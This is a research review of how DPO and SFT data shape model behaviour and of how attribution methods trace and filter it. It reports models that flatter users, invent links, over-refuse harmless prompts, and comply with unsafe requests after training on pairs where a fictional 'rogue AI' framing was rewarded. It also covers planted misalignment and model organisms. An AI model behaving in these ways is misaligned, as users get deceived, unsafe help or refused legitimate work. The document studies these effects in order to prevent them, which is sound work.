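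The regression finds correlates of a preference, which may not be the reasons for it. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues think the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. A model trained on this data could still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

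They also tested whether the refusal feature affects training. When they trained a reward model on LMArena's original labels, it picked the right answer in 8.9% of safety tests, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. This shows that a described feature can affect what a reward model learns. But the method uses no information about the language model to be tuned on the data, so it can't take into account what that model already does.

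### The tuned model as a tilted version of the old one

Bhalla and colleagues start from the formula behind DPO, which tilts the old model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and treat the reward $r$ as a combination of many concepts. Let $c_i(x,y)$ be a classifier's score for how far response $y$ satisfies concept $i$, and let the reward be the sum of the logarithms of these scores. Then

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

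where $\pi_0$ is the model before tuning, $\pi^*$ is the best tuned model and $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Each concept tilts the old model by its own amount.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and one response scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.8 for bold formatting, while another scores 0.3 and 0.4. Tuning multiplies the odds of the first response against the second by 3 for accuracy and by 2 for formatting, for a total factor of 6. Dividing out the formatting score would leave the factor of 3 that the developer wanted.

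This picture assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. The probability that a response has two properties is the product of the separate probabilities only if the properties are independent. If responses with bold text usually also have tables, a classifier for bold text partly detects tables, and dividing out its score changes both.

### Finding the features a dataset favours

To forecast what DPO would change, Bhalla and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on the Olmo 3 instruction data and trained an SAE with about 65,000 latents on its activations. Many latents are too narrow to stand for a behaviour, so they grouped those that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 feature clusters. They then ran the 259,842 preference pairs of Dolci through the model and the SAE:

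1. For each pair, they added up how often each feature cluster is active in the two responses together. They sorted the pairs into 512 groups with similar totals, leaving out the 5% with the least activity.
2. They gave each latent +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the chosen response's tokens, and −1 if it is active on more than 1% of the rejected response's. Averaging over a feature cluster gives the pair's score for that cluster.
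3. They compared the average score inside each group with the average over all other pairs, using Welch's test, which allows the two sets to have different variances.
4. They repeated the comparison separately on the odd and even rows of the dataset, and kept only effects that had the same sign in both halves.

Suppose a cluster has four refusal latents. In one pair, none passes the 1% threshold in the chosen response and three pass it in the rejected one, so the pair's score is −0.75. If scores average −0.30 among pairs about weapons and 0.02 among other pairs, the effect is −0.32, and the forecast is that training will reduce refusals on that subject.

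The first step ignores which response was chosen, because grouping by preference would make the later test circular. Comparing each group with the rest of the data removes tendencies that all groups share, such as longer chosen responses. The split into halves is a weak filter on its own, because noise has the same sign in both halves half the time and there are about 417,000 combinations of group and feature cluster. The ranking therefore uses the smaller of the two half-sample effects, which favours effects that are large in both halves.

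A second version of the method starts from the prompts. It groups latents that are active on similar prompts, then tests whether the difference between chosen and rejected responses changes when a prompt strongly expresses one of these groups. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

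To check the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO, sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after training, and ran them through the SAE. For each cluster of response features, they compared the predicted shift, which is the chosen-minus-rejected difference in the preference data, with the observed change between the SFT and DPO models' own responses. The R² across clusters was 0.9, and it was 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts.

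*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the work, describes the 0.9 more loosely, as the accuracy with which the method predicts which behaviours DPO will amplify or suppress. The 0.9 is an R², so it does not mean that the method predicts nine in ten behaviours correctly, as that description could suggest. A few clusters with large shifts can dominate an R², and formatting and an "assistant-like" tone are prominent throughout this dataset. The prompts also came from the training data, and the same SAE measured both the prediction and the outcome, so a behaviour without a suitable latent would be missing from both. The lower figure of 0.58 is more informative about behaviour that depends on context. Many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data (about 260 pairs), which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

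### Forecasting OLMo 3's values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* forecasts changes in 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. Each of its 43,960 test questions involves a choice between two values. A judge model rates how strongly the answer favours each one, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these comparisons into a score per value. In OLMo 3 7B, safety-related values rose during the final SFT stage and fell again during DPO. *Value Drifts* (2025) found instead that in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, SFT sets the values and preference optimisation rarely changes them much. The effect of preference tuning on values may therefore depend heavily on the preference pairs.

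The forecast uses a vector for each training example and one for each value, which the researchers derived from example answers. They averaged the training vectors and took the dot product of the average with each value vector. A positive product doesn't show that a value will rise, because a value vector can contain a generic component that almost any dataset shares. They therefore compared only rankings, checking whether the values with the highest products rose most.

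They tried three kinds of vector for the training examples:

- the negative gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations
- a difference in activations, which for DPO is the chosen-minus-rejected vector and for SFT compares the training response with the model's own
- the same kind of difference between text embeddings, which don't depend on the model at all

Most forecasts were better than chance. Activations gave the most consistent results and worked better than embeddings for DPO, while embeddings worked better for SFT. The exception among the SFT datasets was one of buggy code, which lowered some safety-related values. Activations predicted this drop moderately well and embeddings did not, presumably because the text is only about programming. For OLMo 3's DPO stage, Sun, Conmy and Engels report in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* a rank correlation of 0.741 between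 the changes predicted from activation differences and the actual changes.

Refusal makes these correlations hard to interpret. For many values, the test's example answer is a refusal, such as declining to copy a protected work out of respect for intellectual property. A model that starts refusing more will score higher on many values at once, so a single correct guess about refusal can look like dozens of correct forecasts. The researchers built a second test from questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse, with no refusals among the example answers. Value changes still correlated with refusal, though less strongly, so the values seem to share a broader safety component. The forecasts were sometimes, but not always, better than refusal alone could explain.

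Using only 1% of a dataset gave similar forecasts, which suggests that the signal for broad values is spread throughout the dataset. A sample this small would not work for narrow behaviours. A 1% sample of Dolci has about 2,600 pairs, and a cluster that makes up 0.1% of the data would contribute only two or three of them.

Two further experiments show that the opposing examples did have an effect, but the other examples outweighed it. Training on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, made the model safer than training on all of it did. DPO on only the less safe half of a helpfulness dataset made the model even less safe than DPO on the full dataset did. These results support using a dataset's average to forecast its effect on the model.

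The average difference between chosen and rejected responses isn't enough to predict the effect of training, however. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but OLMo 3 became less safe. The researchers' explanation is that even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. They also trained on 16,000 of OLMo 3's DPO pairs, once with the original labels and once with every label reversed. The reversed labels, which favoured refusal, changed the values more, perhaps because they reinforced what SFT had already taught. If only the average difference mattered, the two runs should have had equal and opposite effects. The researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

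### Lessons that the text does not show

A language model can also forecast the effects of a dataset by reading it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a judge prompt that asks a model to list the changes that fine-tuning on a dataset would probably cause, even on unrelated prompts. Goodfire objects that this method relies on guessing what a model will learn, whereas features show how the model itself represents the data. The buggy-code result gives this objection some support. But the R² of 0.9 doesn't show that features predict better, because it wasn't compared with the accuracy of a language model's forecasts.

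Some preferences may be hard to forecast by either method. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) studied which brands models recommend and searched OLMo 3's 260,000 DPO pairs for requests for recommendations in 26 categories. Across these requests, chosen answers named the model's preferred brand three times, and rejected answers named it once. The model can hardly have learned its preferences from so few examples, although the search doesn't rule out indirect associations. The model may pick up the taste of the models that wrote or judged the responses and apply it to products that don't appear in the data. A test that counts brand features in the data would then find almost none.

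### Four ways to change what the data teach

A forecast made before training gives developers a chance to intervene. Bhalla and colleagues describe four existing kinds of intervention as ways of "explaining away" a concept, so that the model no longer needs to learn it to fit the labels:

- **Filtering** removes pairs, or single tokens, in which the concept explains the preference.
- **Reward shaping** adds a term for the concept to the DPO margin.
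- **Activation steering** adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so the model already favours the concept without changing its parameters. Developers then remove the direction.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the concept, such as "use bold formatting heavily". The model can attribute the formatting to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.

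With reward shaping, the loss for a pair becomes

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m+\lambda\,[s(\text{chosen})-s(\text{rejected})]\big)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Before training, $m$ is 0 and the gradient's weight is 0.5, apart from the factor $\beta$. If the chosen response scores 3 higher on an unwanted concept and $\lambda$ is 1, the weight falls to $\sigma(-3)$, or 0.047, so the pair teaches about a tenth as much. If the rejected response scores 3 higher, the weight rises to 0.95. This weight applies to everything in the pair, so a pair that combines better reasoning with unwanted flattery also teaches less about reasoning.

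To test the interventions, the researchers planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B, including formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses and replaced about 5% of the DPO pairs with pairs whose chosen response showed the trait. The model trained to mention goblins did so in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. All four interventions could reduce the traits substantially, but filtering single tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words. The researchers took each trait's direction from separate examples written to show it, so the results are evidence only about removing traits that are already known.

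A test on real formatting habits showed the effect of the independence assumption. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one habit, such as bold text, the model usually also produced fewer tables, emojis and dashes. Using SAE features affected the other habits less than using linear probes did, but it also reduced formatting less overall, probably because SAEs split style into narrow features.

### Weaker safeguards

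Training on Dolci was predicted to make the model comply with more unsafe requests. Some of the preference pairs behind this prediction use a fictional framing to excuse the request. In one example from Goodfire, the user casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a drug dealer. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with filtering, which dropped the 5% of pairs that most rewarded compliance over refusal, and with reward shaping, which favoured refusal. The 70B model used a different preference dataset, from the Tulu 3 project. The table shows average rates of harmful responses on safety benchmarks:

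| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Both interventions kept most or all of DPO's gain in accuracy. Reward shaping had the larger effect because it can teach more refusal than the data contain, while filtering can only remove some of what the data teach. But in three of the four models, reward shaping lowered compliance with harmless requests below the SFT level. For OLMo 3 7B, compliance was 90% after SFT, 98% after DPO, 93% with filtering and 80% with reward shaping. A developer who mainly wants to undo the damage might therefore prefer filtering.

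Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement here. Another method steered the chosen responses away from refusal during training, so that the model would have to learn to refuse more strongly. In the 70B model, this only reduced the harmful rate to 17.9%. It also made the refusal direction less effective, as if training had compensated for the intervention. Steering the rejected responses toward refusal instead reduced the rate to 8.8%.

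### Behaviours that the interventions did not fix

The version of the method that starts from prompts found narrower problems. When asked for resources on sensitive topics, the DPO model supplied many more links, most of which did not work. It praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although its general sycophancy barely changed. It also became more willing to write a crude genre of fan fiction and better at naming a benchmark from a description. The last two changes matter less, but few developers would have thought to test for them.

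| Measure (lower is better) | SFT | DPO | DPO with best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links in answers to 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for the user in physics answers (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Rating for typical elements of the fan fiction | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Benchmarks correctly named | 8% | 25% | 23% |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it undid 15% of the increase. In two cases, removing the whole cluster of prompts that had led to the forecast left the score slightly worse than ordinary DPO did. The clusters correctly predicted the direction of these changes, but they can't have been the only cause.

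For the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of similar texts in the SFT data. They suggest that DPO can amplify a habit the model already has by rewarding something related to it, such as fan fiction in general. They also blame a lack of data, because reward shaping worked well where there was more data. For example, applying it to about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, 2.4% of the dataset, made the model's stories more poetic without reducing its accuracy on other tasks.

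A lack of data can't explain the links, though. The best-performing filter removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained a link (3.75% of the dataset), and the model still invented 354 links. Perhaps the remaining pairs reward answers that look well sourced, and the model had already learned to associate links with such answers.

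## Testing data attribution by changing the data and retraining

An attribution score for a training example predicts how the model's behaviour would change if it were trained without that example. Researchers can test the prediction by changing the data and retraining the model. They do this in several ways, and their results differ on which attribution method works best.

### What counts as success

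Most studies remove the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and measure how much the behaviour decreases. The decrease means little without a control that removes the same number of examples at random, because training on less data can weaken a behaviour regardless of which examples are removed.

Removing examples and retraining can miss real causes when the examples are redundant. Suppose 1,000 examples teach a model to flatter and any 200 of them would be enough. Removing the 500 that a perfect ranking puts first then has no effect, so the ranking looks no better than a random one. It helps to also test whether the selected examples are sufficient, either by training on them alone, as Kowal and colleagues did with the most influential 10–20% of their data, or by adding them to data that doesn't produce the behaviour.

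Researchers who plant harmful examples in a dataset can check an attribution method's ranking without retraining by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of selected examples that were planted, and recall is the share of planted examples that the method selected. Both measures assume that the planted examples, and only those, cause the behaviour. A method therefore has lower recall if it correctly ignores a planted example that has no effect.

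The linear datamodeling score tests the whole ranking by correlating a method's predictions with the results of training on many random subsets. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, point out that this takes hundreds of training runs, which makes it infeasible for larger models. The score also reveals little about the effect of removing a whole group of similar examples. If 100 examples teach a behaviour, a random half of the data nearly always contains between 35 and 65 of them, so in practice no subset shows what happens when all 100 are removed.

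Retrained models need separate tests for side effects, because an unwanted behaviour such as flattery can disappear simply because the model hasn't learned to answer questions. These tests will miss damage to abilities that nobody thought to measure.

The last criterion is the time and money required, including for steps other than computing the ranking. In Rosser and Lee's OLMo 3 study, retraining took most of both.

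### The DATE-LM benchmark

DATE-LM has three tasks: selecting data that improve a model, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing a fact in a model's output to the training text that supports it. None of them involves preference pairs.

For the toxicity task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe responses to harmful requests, such as refusals. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were:

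| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

EK-FAC needed too much computation to run on this model, but on a 1-billion-parameter Llama its score fell from 0.609 to 0.334. The attribution methods mistook many refusals for unsafe examples, presumably because both concern the same subjects. The classifier rarely made this mistake.

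This confusion may be less of a problem with preference pairs. If the chosen response refuses a request in one pair and complies in another, the two pairs have roughly opposite difference vectors, even though they share a subject. Goodfire's ranking of the OLMo 2 preference data placed these two kinds of pair at opposite ends.

No method performed best on all three tasks. When Jiao and colleagues selected fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, LESS did no better than the average random selection on any of three target tests, although it needed about eleven times as much compute. A weighted form of activation similarity beat random selection on two of the three tests.

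For the task about facts, names in the supporting texts were replaced, such as Microsoft with Google, so that methods could not identify these texts by shared words alone. Gradient methods then found more of the supporting texts than other methods did in all three models tested. In the largest model, though, the best gradient method scored only slightly higher than activation similarity, at 0.626 compared with 0.625.

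### Filtering the OLMo 3 fine-tuning data

DATE-LM's unsafe examples are planted, so the benchmark can't show whether filtering works on behaviours a model learns from ordinary data. Rosser and Lee tested filtering on such behaviours in OLMo 3.

They started from the 7B model after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They trained a LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for OLMo 3's reasoning model. This fine-tuning was much weaker than the published model's. About 49% of the resulting model's responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for the published model.

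They picked seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers that match the views of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

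Each behaviour had a test of 100 questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader. Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples for each behaviour with four families of methods:

- **Influence functions**, using EK-FAC.
- **Activation methods**, adapted from Goodfire's to compare the shifts in activations that fine-tuning causes.
- **A probe.** OLMo 3 32B wrote responses that strongly showed or strongly avoided the behaviour. A logistic regression learned to separate their activations, which gave a direction for scoring the training examples.
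- **An LLM judge.** Gemini 3 Flash read each example and rated its likely influence on the behaviour from −5 to 5.

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of examples and retrained. Refusal was the only behaviour that responded reliably, and the probe and the judge worked best for it. For the other behaviours, no method significantly outperformed random removal. They also removed progressively more of the data, following the judge's ranking for presenting both sides. That behaviour declined at about the same rate as with random removal.

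The result for validating feelings is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", so the 10% removed could easily have included them all. After retraining, the model still told users that their feelings were valid just as often.

Removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks seemed to have the intended effect, but probably only because the retraining had largely failed. The retrained model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too, so the training run had apparently done little to turn it into an assistant.

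### The planted-data control

The methods might simply have been bad at finding the right examples. Rosser and Lee checked this with their mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, 6,000 examples of each. Training on the harmless half alone does not cause misalignment. The full results of removing 6,000 examples were:

| Method for choosing what to remove | Financial examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
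|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Removing examples at random kept the proportion of harmful examples at about half, but misalignment still fell by almost five percentage points. This drop is the effect of training on less data, so it is the baseline for judging the other methods.

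EK-FAC removed 191 more financial examples than the activation method did, but the model retrained after EK-FAC's removals gave twice as many misaligned answers as the other model. Each model answered eight questions 100 times, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The activation method may have found the financial examples with the strongest effects, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. Either way, recall on planted data was a poor predictor of the result of retraining.

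The control shows that all four methods can find planted examples better than chance, and that removing the right examples can eliminate a behaviour. But it is a much easier task than the main experiment, because the harmful examples all concern one subject and removing half the data is enough to remove them all.

### Why most of the behaviours resisted filtering

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the data, so no 10% of it matters much. Or the mid-trained model may already have the behaviours as part of an assistant-like character, which fine-tuning on almost any assistant data brings out.

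Fine-tuning on coding problems alone still produced most of the behaviours, including presenting both sides and the liberal lean. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after ordinary fine-tuning, and refusal did not increase. Coding problems contain hardly any political opinions to imitate, so the liberal lean must come from something less direct than imitation.

This result fits both explanations, since coding answers might also contain weak signals. Other tests support the second. When Rosser and Lee made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its training data, it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on nearly every behaviour, and for some the gap disappeared. They also cut off responses from the published SFT model just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model usually produced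 the behaviour, except for refusal and validating feelings.

The model therefore seems to learn refusal from the fine-tuning data. Adding the top 25% of examples for refusal to the coding data restored refusal, so those examples were sufficient as well as necessary. In contrast, removing the bold markers from training documents did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

Validating feelings is harder to explain, because fine-tuning seems to teach it but filtering the data didn't remove it. Removing 10% of the data had more effect on this behaviour when the researchers started from the pretrained model, before mid-training, and trained for four times as long. Part of the behaviour may therefore come from mid-training, even though the mid-trained model seldom shows it unprompted.

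The fine-tune was weak, with half of its responses unusable, and a test of 100 questions can miss a modest effect. The judge's instructions may also have been a poor fit. They told it to look for deference, hedging and uncritical compliance whichever behaviour it was rating, and these have little to do with bold text. But the other methods didn't use those instructions, and they failed too.

Independent evidence suggests that a topic's frequency in the data is a poor guide to what a model learns. *Watch the Weights* (2025) examined the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed an OLMo model's parameters. Three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the sampled SFT and DPO data. None concerned politics, although political content made up 1.7–3.7%.

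### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Removing examples is also a weak intervention, so a ranking might identify important examples even if removing them changes little. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three interventions on the same examples. The main behaviour studied was abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

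One study used EK-FAC to rank the SFT data for four models by its predicted effect on abstention. The study then selected the 2.5% of examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. The interventions were to delete these examples, double their weight, or keep the prompts and replace the responses with ones that either abstain or answer the question. The order of the training data stayed fixed, so reshuffling couldn't cause differences between runs.

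Deletion and doubling had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten to abstain | Examples predicted to strengthen abstention, rewritten | Examples predicted to weaken abstention, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
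| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting an example has more effect than deleting or reweighting it because the new response can push the model much harder than the original did. Suppose the original response pushes the model toward abstention by 0.1, and an abstaining response to the same prompt would push it by 2. Deleting the example changes the total by −0.1, and doubling its weight changes it by +0.1. Rewriting the example to abstain removes the original 0.1 and adds 2, for a change of +1.9.

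The experiment shows that influence functions are good at finding examples that can be rewritten to teach a behaviour, but not that those examples taught it originally. Rewriting raised abstention at both ends of the ranking, even though the original responses were supposed to have opposite effects. The selected examples often concerned unanswerable questions, which suit abstaining responses. Finding out why a model abstains still requires testing what happens when examples are deleted, and here deletion gave little support to the ranking.

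Finding relevant examples isn't trivial, though. Luo and colleagues also selected examples with a probe for unanswerable questions. This worked about as well when they rewrote the responses to discourage abstention, but much less well when they rewrote them to encourage it, probably because many of the original responses were already abstentions.

The pattern was similar for safety refusal in OLMo 2 7B. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, the original model scored 0.79 for safety. Deleting or doubling examples left the score between 0.76 and 0.79, regardless of which examples were chosen. Rewriting responses as refusals in the examples predicted to strengthen refusal raised the score to 0.88, but it also lowered the score on a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous from 0.52 to 0.25.

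When the new responses complied instead, the safety score fell to 0.33 for those examples and 0.35 for random ones, so nearly all of the drop came from the new responses rather than the choice of examples. The choice mattered more on another safety benchmark, where the scores were 0.42 and 0.63 respectively.

Swapping the labels of a preference pair is a milder form of rewriting, because it reverses which response the model is trained to prefer without adding new text. Swapping labels in Goodfire's OLMo 2 experiment reduced harmful compliance more than removing pairs did, which fits the same pattern.

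### Why narrow fine-tunes are easy to trace

Researchers often test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known, unusual behaviour. Most are made by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training makes the behaviour unrealistically easy to detect.

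Researchers studied 33 model organisms, based on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each, they computed the average activation difference between the fine-tuned model and the original on the first five tokens of random web text. Adding this difference to the activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even though the web text was unrelated to that data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models did so in 39% of cases, even with ten times as many questions.

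The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant shift, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting other text. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text mostly removed the trace, and ordinary chat tuning left little or none.

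In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) extended this to preference tuning. They gave small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. One method built the quirk into OLMo 2's real DPO data. They adjusted the training so that all versions of a model showed its quirk about equally often, then tried to discover the quirk from the activations.

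The versions with the quirk built into the DPO data were often harder to interpret than those fine-tuned afterwards, but the ranking of the training methods depended on the quirk, the model and the tool. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* raises the related concern that existing model organisms, including emergently misaligned ones, also behave unrealistically.

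These studies tested tools for reading activations, not methods for ranking training data, but their training setup probably makes ranking easier too. A constant shift along one direction gives activation methods a clear target. If the harmful examples share a subject, their gradients are likely to be similar, and a judge can recognise them by reading them. Few examples teach the opposite behaviour, and the original model doesn't already show the harmful one.

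Mixing in unrelated data only partly solves this problem. Half of the data in the financial-advice control were harmless conversations, but the judge still found 97% of the harmful examples.

### Why different methods win

| Experiment | Training | Behaviour | Share of data removed | Most effective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, harmful compliance | DPO | natural | 8% | activation differences |
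| OLMo 3, refusal | SFT | natural | 10–25% | probe and LLM judge |
| OLMo 3, six other behaviours | SFT | natural | 10–25% | none reliably better than random |
| Risky financial advice | SFT | planted | 50% | LLM judge |
| "Evil" trait in Qwen | SFT | planted | varied | Concept Influence |
| Abstention, four models | SFT | natural | 2.5% | only EK-FAC tested, no reliable effect |

Part of the disagreement comes from using the same name for different methods. The judge in the OLMo 2 experiment rated toxicity, while Rosser and Lee gave theirs a description of the behaviour itself. Goodfire uses "probe" for a behaviour vector that it computes by averaging activation differences. Rosser and Lee's probe is a trained classifier, and it beat their version of Goodfire's method in the control.

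The difference between SFT and DPO could explain why activation differences performed best on OLMo 2, since SFT data contain no rejected response to subtract. But the type of training doesn't determine whether filtering works. Filtering SFT data changed refusal behaviour, while the DPO model that invented links kept inventing them after Bhalla and colleagues filtered its data. No one seems to have compared the same rankings on SFT and DPO versions of the same data.

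The judge succeeded on financial advice partly because the behaviour had been planted in the training data. But filtering can also work on behaviours that were not planted, since the refusals in OLMo 3 and the harmful compliance in OLMo 2 both came from ordinary training data.

The kind of behaviour explains the results better. Both natural successes involve refusing or complying with harmful requests. The mid-trained OLMo 3 model did not refuse, and training on code did not make it refuse, so refusal had to come from particular examples, which are easy to recognise. Formatting and tone appear in most of the data, or the model already had them before fine-tuning. Even so, refusal isn't always easy to filter out. In OLMo 2 7B, deleting 2.5% of the SFT data hardly changed it.

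That removal may have been too small, and the share of data removed can change which method performs best. In the OLMo 2 experiment, activation differences did worse than the judge and LESS at the smallest removal size. A method that finds the few strongest examples well can still be poor at finding the thousands of weaker ones that come next. But removing more data doesn't make an ineffective ranking work when the behaviour has other sources. For most behaviours in OLMo 3, removing 25% of the data instead of 10% still gave no clear advantage over removing examples at random.
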